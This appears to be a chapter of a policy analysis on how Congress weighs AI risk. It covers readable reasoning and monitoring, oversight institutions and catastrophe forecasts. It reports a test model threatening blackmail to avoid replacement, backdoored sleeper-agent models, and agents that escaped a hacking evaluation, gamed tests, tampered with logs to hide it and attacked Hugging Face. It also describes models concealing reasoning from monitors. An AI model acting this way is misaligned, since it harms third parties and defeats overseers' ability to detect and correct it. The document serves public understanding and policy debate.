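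A model's written reasoning can show overseers why it did something, whereas with most software they can see what a program did but have to work out the reason themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and that developers could lose the opportunity through the way they build their models. Training mostly rewards a model for getting the right result, so its text may drift into shorthand or a mixture of languages if that works just as well. A developer might also find that a model runs faster or performs better if it does more of its work in internal numbers instead of in writing.

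Readable reasoning also helps after something goes wrong. An investigator who can read an agent's plan has a better chance of telling an accident from a deliberate attempt to get around a safeguard. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines legal accountability.

Hobbhahn explained "Minus 12 months" by saying that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand. A lay listener could easily take the phrase to mean something much broader, that AI systems had spent a year talking to one another in a secret language. That listener might decide that human oversight had already failed, and then support an immediate ban, or no action at all if it seemed too late for rules.

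Hobbhahn answered Gallego's question about communication by talking about reasoning. A model can write garbled notes to itself and still report to its user in plain English. Agents that pass messages to one another may also use ordinary sentences, which a monitor can read. An example from one model also doesn't show how many others have the same problem.

A trained listener would want to know how much of the text was unreadable, and whether that made misbehaviour harder to catch. Testers can set up tasks in which they know an agent has misbehaved, then count how many cases a monitor catches with and without the reasoning text. If the numbers are close, the strange language matters less than it sounds, because the monitor can still use the agent's commands, the files it changes and the websites it contacts. If the monitor misses far more cases without the text, losing it would be serious.

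The same listener would pay more attention to the trend than to the date. Constantin reported that month, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Missing text is a worse problem than odd text because a translator can't recover what a model never wrote.

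Technical training doesn't make these questions easy. According to Constantin, people arguing about Astra had written the 2025 warning together, and OpenAI's chief scientist was one of its authors. They all knew what readable reasoning was and why it mattered, but still disagreed about what was happening in a particular model.

Gallego got the most useful answer of the exchange with a question that required no technical training. He asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems, and Hobbhahn said that researchers did not yet have a reliable technical solution. They could train other models to interpret the unreadable text, but he called that "a very brittle solution". One weakness is that nobody can check the interpretation without being able to read the original. Gallego could also have asked two equally plain questions, "Is this one model or all of them?" and "What can you still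 catch?"

Staff could pursue questions the senators had no time to ask. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) linked to Hobbhahn's full written testimony on the day of the hearing, so staff could compare his three-word answer with a longer statement. They might also notice that Apollo offers a monitoring product, which gives the company a reason to stress the need for monitoring, though Hobbhahn's admission that nobody has a reliable fix does little to promote that product.

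Understanding the answer changes which policies look sensible. If developers' choices partly determine whether reasoning stays readable, Congress has options between a ban and doing nothing. It could require companies to measure how well monitors work on each new model and to report any decline. It could go further and prohibit methods that make reasoning unreadable, but if those methods made models much cheaper to run, the prohibition would have a real economic cost. Nobody in the exchange gave a figure for that cost.

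### The office Congress closed

Congress once had its own office for studying the likely effects of new technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its staff consulted outside experts and usually set out several policy options with the consequences of each, leaving the choice to members. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing.

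In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment to cut Congress's own spending. The office then had about 140 staff and cost around $22 million a year. Some members also thought its reports arrived too late to help with votes, or leaned towards the Democrats. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so appropriating money would be enough to reopen it. House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final law did not include the money.

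Two other bodies now do parts of the work. The Congressional Research Service writes reports and confidential memos for members, often quickly, and doesn't recommend policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, began a small number of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Its studies are thorough but often take a year or more. The OTA was also slow, and a reopened office would need to work faster. An 18-month report on readable reasoning that began in September 2025 would still be unfinished, and the models it described would already be out of date.

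Britain's Parliament has had a similar office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. It publishes short briefings as well as longer work, which suits a subject that changes quickly. A member can learn from a four-page note what a term means and where experts disagree, though the note can't replace a new study of a disputed claim.

Fellowships bring technical people into congressional offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973. TechCongress has sent technologists since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service has more recently placed fellows who work on AI and biotechnology. A fellow who has built software can tell a member within minutes that a witness has answered a different question from the one asked. But most fellows stay for only a year or so, and the office then loses what they know about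 its bills.

Outside donors also pay for much of this help. The foundation then known as Open Philanthropy, which gives heavily to research on catastrophic AI risk, funded Horizon's early fellows. Critics objected that this could lead congressional offices to focus more on catastrophe and less on harms such as biased decisions. The funding doesn't show that any fellow gave bad advice, but an office that relies on one fellow for technical judgement would be unlikely to notice if the advice were slanted. Permanent staff on public salaries would reduce that dependence.

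### Trained members who disagree

A few members need little of this help. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and ran a video game company. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, studied computer science at Stanford before he became a lawyer. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, began a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Obernolte and Lieu led a House task force on AI, which had 12 members from each party and published its recommendations in December 2024.

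Legislators with technical training still support different policies. Obernolte wants a national framework that would override many state AI laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Beyer's draft bill would let a federal regulator block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Lieu has pressed for a compulsory "kill switch". *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in in support of the proposal.

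Members can agree about what a model can do and still differ over how far to trust companies, or whether the burden of a patchwork of state laws outweighs the protection it offers. A degree in computer science doesn't settle those questions. Agreement doesn't require a shared technical education either. Lieu's partner on the kill switch bill, Nathaniel Moran, is a Texas Republican and a lawyer without Lieu's background in computing. Three trained members are too few to support a general rule, but party seems to predict their views on state laws at least as well as training does.

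Members can gain only so much by following their best-informed colleagues, because those colleagues disagree. A Republican who looks to Obernolte and a Democrat who looks to Beyer will both get knowledgeable guidance, but it will differ on state law. Even within one party, the experts and leaders may disagree. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who favoured compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules.

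Even without agreement, trained members can still help their colleagues by catching a definition that would cover the wrong systems or identifying which part of a dispute is about facts. Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are starting a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. A caucus, which is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, can arrange briefings but can't compel witnesses or send bills to the floor.

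### Proposals for a select committee on AI

In the autumn of 2026 several legislators called for something stronger than a caucus. A select committee is one that a chamber creates for a particular subject, often for a limited time. The resolution that creates it determines its powers, which may or may not include writing bills. The main proposals were:

- Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee in September, and Lieu privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders, according to Solender.
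- Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate committee on 29 September, as reported by Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.
- Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for majority leader to consider one in a letter of 19 November, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026).
- Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a committee drawn from both chambers and both parties. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, also backs a joint committee, as a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

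Supporters of a single AI committee want members and staff who will keep working on the subject after the latest scandal has passed. Commerce committees now deal with the industry, Judiciary with liability, Armed Services with weapons and Homeland Security with attacks on infrastructure. Members of each may see only part of the trade-off, such as the growth a rule would slow or the attack it might prevent. A single committee could hear about both and hire specialists whom no individual office could afford.

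Existing committees have reasons to resist. Some House members privately objected that the new panel could clash with standing committees over jurisdiction, Solender reported, although most sources said the idea had wide support. A chair who gives up jurisdiction over AI loses control of AI bills, and therefore influence over one of the country's largest industries. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published her own principles for AI regulation by October, including a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A new committee might repeat work that her committee had begun.

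There are reasons for the objection besides protecting existing committees' jurisdiction. Standing committees know the industries and agencies they oversee, while an AI committee might understand models well but know little about hospitals or power grids. Starting a committee also takes time, since leaders have to agree on its powers, choose members and hire staff. Hickenlooper proposed that the committee "complement" the others, which would avoid some conflict. But giving it the power to write bills would worsen the dispute over jurisdiction, and without that power its members would have to persuade other committees to act on what they learn.

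A select committee could also give other legislators an excuse to stop learning about AI. The anonymous lawmaker who thought staff time on AI would be wasted supported the idea for that reason. Legislators outside the committee would still vote on its bills and would need to understand them.

Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. It could send bills to both chambers, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. Its members learned a great deal about nuclear technology and had more power over it than most committees have over their subjects. Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of nuclear power that played down safety concerns, and Congress abolished it in 1977. People who volunteer to spend years on a technology may like or fear it more than their colleagues do, so a committee on AI could be biased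 in either direction. Rotating its members would reduce that risk, but the committee would lose some expertise.

Partisanship could weaken the proposal too. Hickenlooper argued in his letter that a committee would help make Democrats the party Americans trusted on AI, which gives Republicans little reason to join. Even an expert committee would have to work in the open for outsiders to check its reasoning. Hickok and Rotenberg consider this the main lesson of Schumer's closed forums. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to organise their work on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

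### Regulating without full understanding

Some people conclude from Congress's lack of expertise that only those who fully understand a technology should regulate it. Technical ignorance can produce bad law, for example on kill switches for AI models. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't easily shut down copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A legislator who doesn't know that models are distributed in both ways could vote for a kill switch that works on only some of them.

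If legislators needed full technical understanding to make decisions about AI, no one would qualify. Developers choose the training method and the data, but they can't fully explain why a finished model behaves as it does, which is why interpretability research exists. AISI notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Legislators who waited for full understanding would leave the decisions to companies that also lack it and that profit from releasing the models.

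Regulators in other fields don't wait for a complete technical understanding. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but scientists still can't completely explain how they cause unconsciousness. Regulators can still approve a new one based on which doses work and how many patients have serious reactions. To do this, they need to know how to read a trial and have the power to demand one. AI trials are harder to interpret because a model may behave differently in a test than in use, which is a reason to ask for better tests.

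People also usually apply the claim to only one side. A member who votes against a safety rule has judged that the danger is too small, the rule too weak or the cost too high, and that takes as much understanding as voting in favour. The lawmaker who dismissed Coxon was making a technical judgement too, without having studied the subject.

It is much more convincing to claim only that someone who understands the technology should work out what a rule would do before legislators pass it. That person can be a staff member, a GAO scientist or an agency official. Congress often sets an aim in law and leaves the technical details to an agency, but it now has to word such laws more carefully. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a judge who knows no more about AI than the legislators did may decide what a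 vague technical term means.

Engineers, companies and legislators could divide the work on readable reasoning fairly cleanly. CAISI's engineers could design tests of how often a monitor catches a misbehaving agent, and update them as models change. Companies could run the tests and report the results. Legislators would then have to decide how many missed cases to tolerate, and how much slower or more expensive they would let AI become to reduce that number.

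## Judging claims of catastrophe

Legislators can't estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past ones, because there have been none, so they have to judge a warning in other ways. They can ask what the witness knows and stands to gain, whether other experts agree, how the disaster would happen, and whether anything similar has already happened.

All of these signs can mislead legislators. The people who build frontier models know them best, but they often own shares in the companies that sell them. Experts may agree because they learned from the same few colleagues. A detailed account of a disaster tends to sound more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Incidents are harder to dismiss, but if legislators wait for one before acting, the first could be catastrophic.

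### The Lords' three-year forecast

Legislators rarely give a timeframe when they judge AI risk, but Britain's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did in February 2024, when it finished an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee concluded that a catastrophe was not likely within three years, though it could not rule one out. It defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths in Britain and damage in the tens of billions, a far higher threshold than the one California later wrote into law. It also thought it almost certain that AI would not threaten human existence within three years, and highly likely that it would not within ten.

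The peers had no serious incident to examine, so they relied on what experts told them and on whether they could see how existing models might lead to mass harm. They thought AI would mostly make familiar crimes, such as fraud and hacking, cheaper and easier. They also found that nobody had agreed on the warning signs of a sudden, uncontrollable jump in ability, and they asked Britain's AI Safety Institute to identify them. They wanted the government to focus less on remote dangers and more on AI's opportunities.

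Anyone can check the forecast because the committee specified a scale of disaster and a three-year period, which ends in February 2027. No catastrophe on that scale had occurred by December 2026, so the forecast will probably come true. This is a weak test of the committee's judgement, though, because a peer who put the chance at one in a thousand and a peer who put it at one in three could both have agreed to "not likely".

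Verbal probabilities can also sound more reassuring than they are. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. If the committee was using that scale when it said an existential disaster was "highly likely" not to happen within ten years, it left a 10% to 20% chance of one, which is about as alarming as anything Anthropic's staff said in 2026. The peers probably meant a much smaller chance, since they also wrote that there was no cause for panic, but a reader can't tell how much smaller.

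### Blackmail tests at a hearing about China

In June 2025 the House select committee on China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a critical account by thezvi based on the video, reports that most of the discussion was about winning, but members of both parties also asked whether people could lose control of AI.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he described as a rogue AI army breaking loose from human control. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's testers had given its model Claude the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and Claude often threatened to expose the affair. Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally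 until they receive a particular signal. Anthropic's researchers had trained this hidden behaviour into models to see whether ordinary safety training would remove it, and it often didn't.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Dunn not to worry about AI using his bank details against him, because the company publishes such findings. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He was right to be unsatisfied, because publishing a fault lets other people learn about it but doesn't fix it. But Anthropic's testers had built the situation to tempt the model, so the experiment could show that Claude was capable of blackmail, not how often it would try it in a real office.

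Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later co-wrote the kill switch bill, asked about one way a disaster could happen. He said that an AI system in effect writes its own rules, and that such systems would soon do their own research and development. Clark answered that nobody would want a model capable of blackmail to design its successor. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network called automated AI research the red line. The blackmail experiment matters more if models design other models, because a fault in one could spread to all the models it designs.

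The format limited how far members could pursue this. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence so late in her turn that no witness had time to respond. Another member asked whether independent testing should be compulsory. Clark thought it was too early to decide and said experts should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027.

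Members and critics suspected Clark's motives for opposite reasons. thezvi accused Anthropic of understating, for strategic reasons, how bad it knew the situation to be. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, noted that some of Anthropic's staff had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

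On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that the people building it earnestly believed this. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), he had spent three years in the industry, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked on safety at Anthropic, backed him publicly. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could come in the next few years. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

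Solender reported that Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He had been at the company for only four months, but that is long enough to learn what colleagues fear, which was the subject of much of his post. Hubinger and Marks could confirm that part from their own experience, but having the same fears did not show that the fears were justified.

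The opinions of three people from one company are also not independent, because they read much of the same research and talk to the same people. Someone who worries about AI is more likely to apply to Anthropic, whose founders set it up to work on safety.

Wider samples give lower estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions put it at about 0.4%. Months of debate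 barely narrowed the gap. Both studies predate the models that frightened Coxon, and they support treating extinction as a possibility that many qualified people take seriously, but not as a settled forecast.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson told lawmakers not to panic, mainly because he feared losing ground to China. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". All of them had seen the same warning, so their differences must have come from what they already believed about AI, companies and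 regulation.

Senator Josh Hawley used the warning without fully accepting it. Two days after Coxon's post, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he had cited the fears of extinction to strengthen his inquiry into OpenAI. At the end of the month, Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would cause extinction but was deeply concerned about the cyberattacks that agents had already carried out (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). A legislator can defend that position without choosing between Coxon's estimate and a sceptic's, because the attacks alone might justify some rules.

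### The Hugging Face incident before the Senate

Sam Altman was not among the five witnesses who testified before Hawley's Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, so the senators learned about OpenAI's worst known incident from outsiders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, while OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks.

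Chris Painter gave the fullest account. He is president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the incident with another research group, Redwood Research. OpenAI had been measuring its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Liu reported Painter's figures:

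- OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents for the evaluation.
- Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Painter testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with records of their actions. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

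The agents were exchanging messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. Statistically, this is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 separate events, so these figures don't show that 7% of AI agents will turn to crime. The next company to launch 10,000 agents might see no attack at all, or might see most of them join in.

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) opens by arguing that policymakers need reliable facts about what people "have actually observed from AI systems". Those facts were incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told the senators that there had been several such incidents. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one, and gave it six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without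 being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams similarly complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the break-in had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony after serious AI incidents.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the recent incidents "warning shots". He studies scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. In a post that day, he wrote that scheming had once been only a thought experiment, and gave figures for how fast the systems were improving. In May 2025, Claude could make the code for training a small model run three times as fast, and by April 2026, 52 times as fast. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An unreleased OpenAI model had also resolved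 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

These figures support what Moran and Clark said about automated research the year before. But they are evidence of ability, and a very capable system is dangerous only if something also goes wrong with its goals or users.

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes how that might happen. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, they will run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. The people in charge will resemble a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by AI, and they will depend on explanations that AI systems write for them. If those systems have picked up goals that nobody intended, they could pass them on to their successors, and people may not notice until it is too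 late.

He gave three reasons for expecting people to miss the problem. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. They are also becoming better than people at hacking, which could help them conceal evidence.

Kokotajlo put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. A senator who half-listened might have taken this for the chance of a catastrophe. Several such numbers were circulating that autumn, and they measured different things:

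| Speaker | What might happen | When | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | Before the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Amodei | AI goes "really, really badly" | No date given | 25% |
| Kokotajlo | Companies automate AI research | By the end of 2028 | About 50% |

To turn Kokotajlo's estimate into the chance of a disaster, a legislator has to estimate how likely the remaining steps are. Suppose a worried senator accepts his 50%, then gives an 80% chance that the resulting systems have harmful goals, an 80% chance that nobody notices in time, and a 50% chance that the systems can then do enormous damage. Multiplying these gives 16%. A calmer colleague might accept the same 50% but use 30%, 50% and 10% for the other steps, which gives less than 1%. Their results differ by a factor of about twenty even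 though they agree on the only number Kokotajlo offered, so the useful questions for a witness are about the later steps.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence for two of them. According to Kokotajlo, the agents knew they were acting outside their assigned tasks. They also tried to conceal it. But people found out, and the incident provides almost no evidence about whether such a group could cause mass death.

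Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the senators more about physical damage than any other witness. Liu reported that he described an attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker had help from an AI system. The system pointed the attacker to the network that ran the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed the default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was speeding up attacks and letting less skilled people carry them out, but not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. He also warned that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, so the next target might not have changed its passwords.

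Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, mostly addressed who should pay for damage. Nobody on the subcommittee seems to have disputed Painter's account of the break-in, but the senators disagreed about what it was evidence of. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly raised the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. His colleague Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and the reporting of incidents. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, concluded that voluntary promises from companies would not be enough, and Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill for federal testing of advanced models.

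### The case for discounting the warnings

The senior committee Democrat told Solender that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. This rule of thumb serves legislators well most of the time. Lobbyists constantly tell them that a bill will destroy an industry or that a budget cut will kill thousands of people, and most of these predictions turn out to be exaggerated. A member who believed them all could never set priorities.

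AI companies have previously warned of harms that largely did not occur. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is feeble by the standards of 2026. A sceptic can reasonably expect some of today's fears to look just as excessive in a few years.

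Sceptics also question the companies' motives. Warning that a product could end the world can also be a way to advertise its power. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors were discussing a value of nearly $2 trillion for the company, about 42 times its revenue. According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He also complained that Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" did not tell people how AI could defend them against the same threats.

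Hawley also distrusted the executives because, he said, as soon as they admitted their product was out of control, they denied responsibility for it, asked for an exemption from competition law and tried to write the regulations themselves. By contrast, Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI would be straightforward because even the industry wanted it. If Hawley is right, a company's call for regulation is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because the company may expect the rules to hold back its competitors.

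But motives alone can't settle whether a warning is true. Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate the danger, as Moreno suspected, and to play it down, as thezvi had suspected the year before. Its share prospectus warned investors about risks from government action, and frightening Congress makes such action more likely. Coxon had given up his shares, so Moreno's objection barely applies to him. If Amodei had believed there was a 25% chance of a terrible outcome and kept quiet until after the sale, investors would have had a much better reason to complain.

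Some sceptics object to the word "rogue", which the subcommittee put in the title of its hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The technology writer Glyn Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues (*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, 2026). A reader who pictures a rebellious agent may forget that OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the level of supervision. Moody doesn't dismiss the incidents themselves. He counts three major ones, including a case in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator.

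The conditions of the Hugging Face test give sceptics their best factual argument. TechSpot reported that, according to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards and an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. The company had also deliberately given them hacking problems. A customer's assistant doing a routine task with its safeguards on might never behave this way, which is a good reason not to generalise from the incident to every AI product. But AI companies will keep testing powerful prototypes with reduced safeguards, because they need to know what the models can do. In July the barrier between such a test and the rest of the internet failed, and a more capable prototype would be harder to contain.

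These objections justify considerable doubt about any particular date or percentage, but they are much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe is too small to matter. A legislator who halves Hubinger's estimate because of his employer, and halves it again because experts disagree, still gets more than 2%.

### From one incident to the next

A single incident is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. Since July 2026, legislators can no longer reasonably doubt that hundreds of agents would cooperate on a crime nobody had asked them to commit. Judging how large the next incident will be is much harder, and people on both sides of the argument have been too quick to do it.

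Seismologists can estimate the chance of a huge earthquake from small ones because they have recorded so many of both. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Nobody has established a similar relationship for AI incidents. Three major cases are far too few, and the systems involved will be out of date within months. Serious AI incidents might become rarer as they get larger, as earthquakes do, or a few large ones might account for nearly all the damage.

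The phrase "warning shot" can mislead because it implies that a worse accident will follow. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released little radiation, and American commercial reactors have had no worse accident since, partly because regulators and operators changed how they trained staff and ran the plants. In 1986, a reactor of a different design exploded at Chernobyl. To predict either outcome from the 1979 accident, someone would also have needed to know about the reactors' designs and operators.

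For AI, the equivalent knowledge is why the incident stopped where it did. If the agents stopped because a safeguard worked, a legislator can ask whether it would work on a stronger model. If they stopped because they had no use for further damage, or because someone happened to notice, luck limited the harm. Investigators with six days and the company's permission may not be able to answer such questions, which is a practical reason to give them more access.

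### Years without a disaster

Sceptics can also point out that people have had billions of conversations with ChatGPT over four years without a catastrophe, but this is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the yearly risk were 1%, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 96%. If it were 10%, the chance would still be 66%. A member who initially thought these two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one, but only by about 59 to 41. The four years are strong evidence only against the view that a catastrophe was almost certain by now.

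Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. For most of those four years, AI systems were much weaker than the ones now in use. A model that could barely write working code in 2022 could not have broken into a computer system on its own, so its harmlessness is little evidence that agents capable of doing so are safe.

NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. By late January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times and returned safely each time. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging seals in the booster rockets on some flights, but managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. On the next flight a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers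 put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

NASA at least knew how many flights there had been and which seals were damaged. Kim worried that policymakers don't know the true number of AI incidents, because companies may never report many of them. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of the German wiki for months before the public did. A lack of reported incidents might therefore mean that AI is safe, or only that companies haven't disclosed the incidents they know about.

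Test results have the same weakness. Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had apparently received some training in good behaviour and got reasonable-looking scores when OpenAI tested for it. A test that finds no failure is stronger evidence if the testers tried hard to provoke one, the model could not tell it was being tested, and someone outside the company could check the records.

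## Giving everyday harms their place

In September 2025 three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what had happened to their children after long conversations with chatbots. Two of the children had died by suicide. The next month, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The full committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *AI Law Center* (2026), the law firm Orrick's tracker of AI bills.

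### Victims, laws and committees

People tend to do more for one person they can picture than for many they can't, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The effect is small on average in experiments on charitable giving, so it can't be the only reason legislators take up everyday harms first.

Existing law also makes everyday harms easier to legislate against. Fraud was a crime long before voice cloning, and federal law has banned racial discrimination in hiring since 1964, so a legislator who wants to address the AI version of either can amend a statute that courts already understand. The committees that handle crime and consumer protection can take up such a bill at once. For loss of control over AI, there is no existing statute to amend, and no committee is dedicated to it.

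State legislatures follow the same pattern. *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that most efforts in 2025 dealt with concrete matters such as government agencies' own use of AI, consumer protection and children's safety. States had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. One of that year's laws, in Maine, bans therapy chatbots, as the start-up advocacy group Engine noted in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

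Congressional staff expect Congress to act sooner on children's online safety than on general AI rules. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) polled senior aides, and 43% thought Congress was likely to pass online protections for children before the end of the year. Only 11% thought the same of a federal AI framework.

Some everyday harms are much harder to see than others. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice soon finds out, but a job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her because of her race. An employer who cuts staff seldom has to say whether AI was the reason. Legislators can't see these harms until somebody collects statistics on them, and they may disagree about whether to require that.

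Federal policy also departs from the pattern. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents covered system security and robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, more often than most social and economic risks. Security includes protection against ordinary hackers, so this doesn't show that concern about catastrophe dominated federal policy. Many of the documents also came from the executive branch, not from legislators.

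### A survey of 129 state legislators

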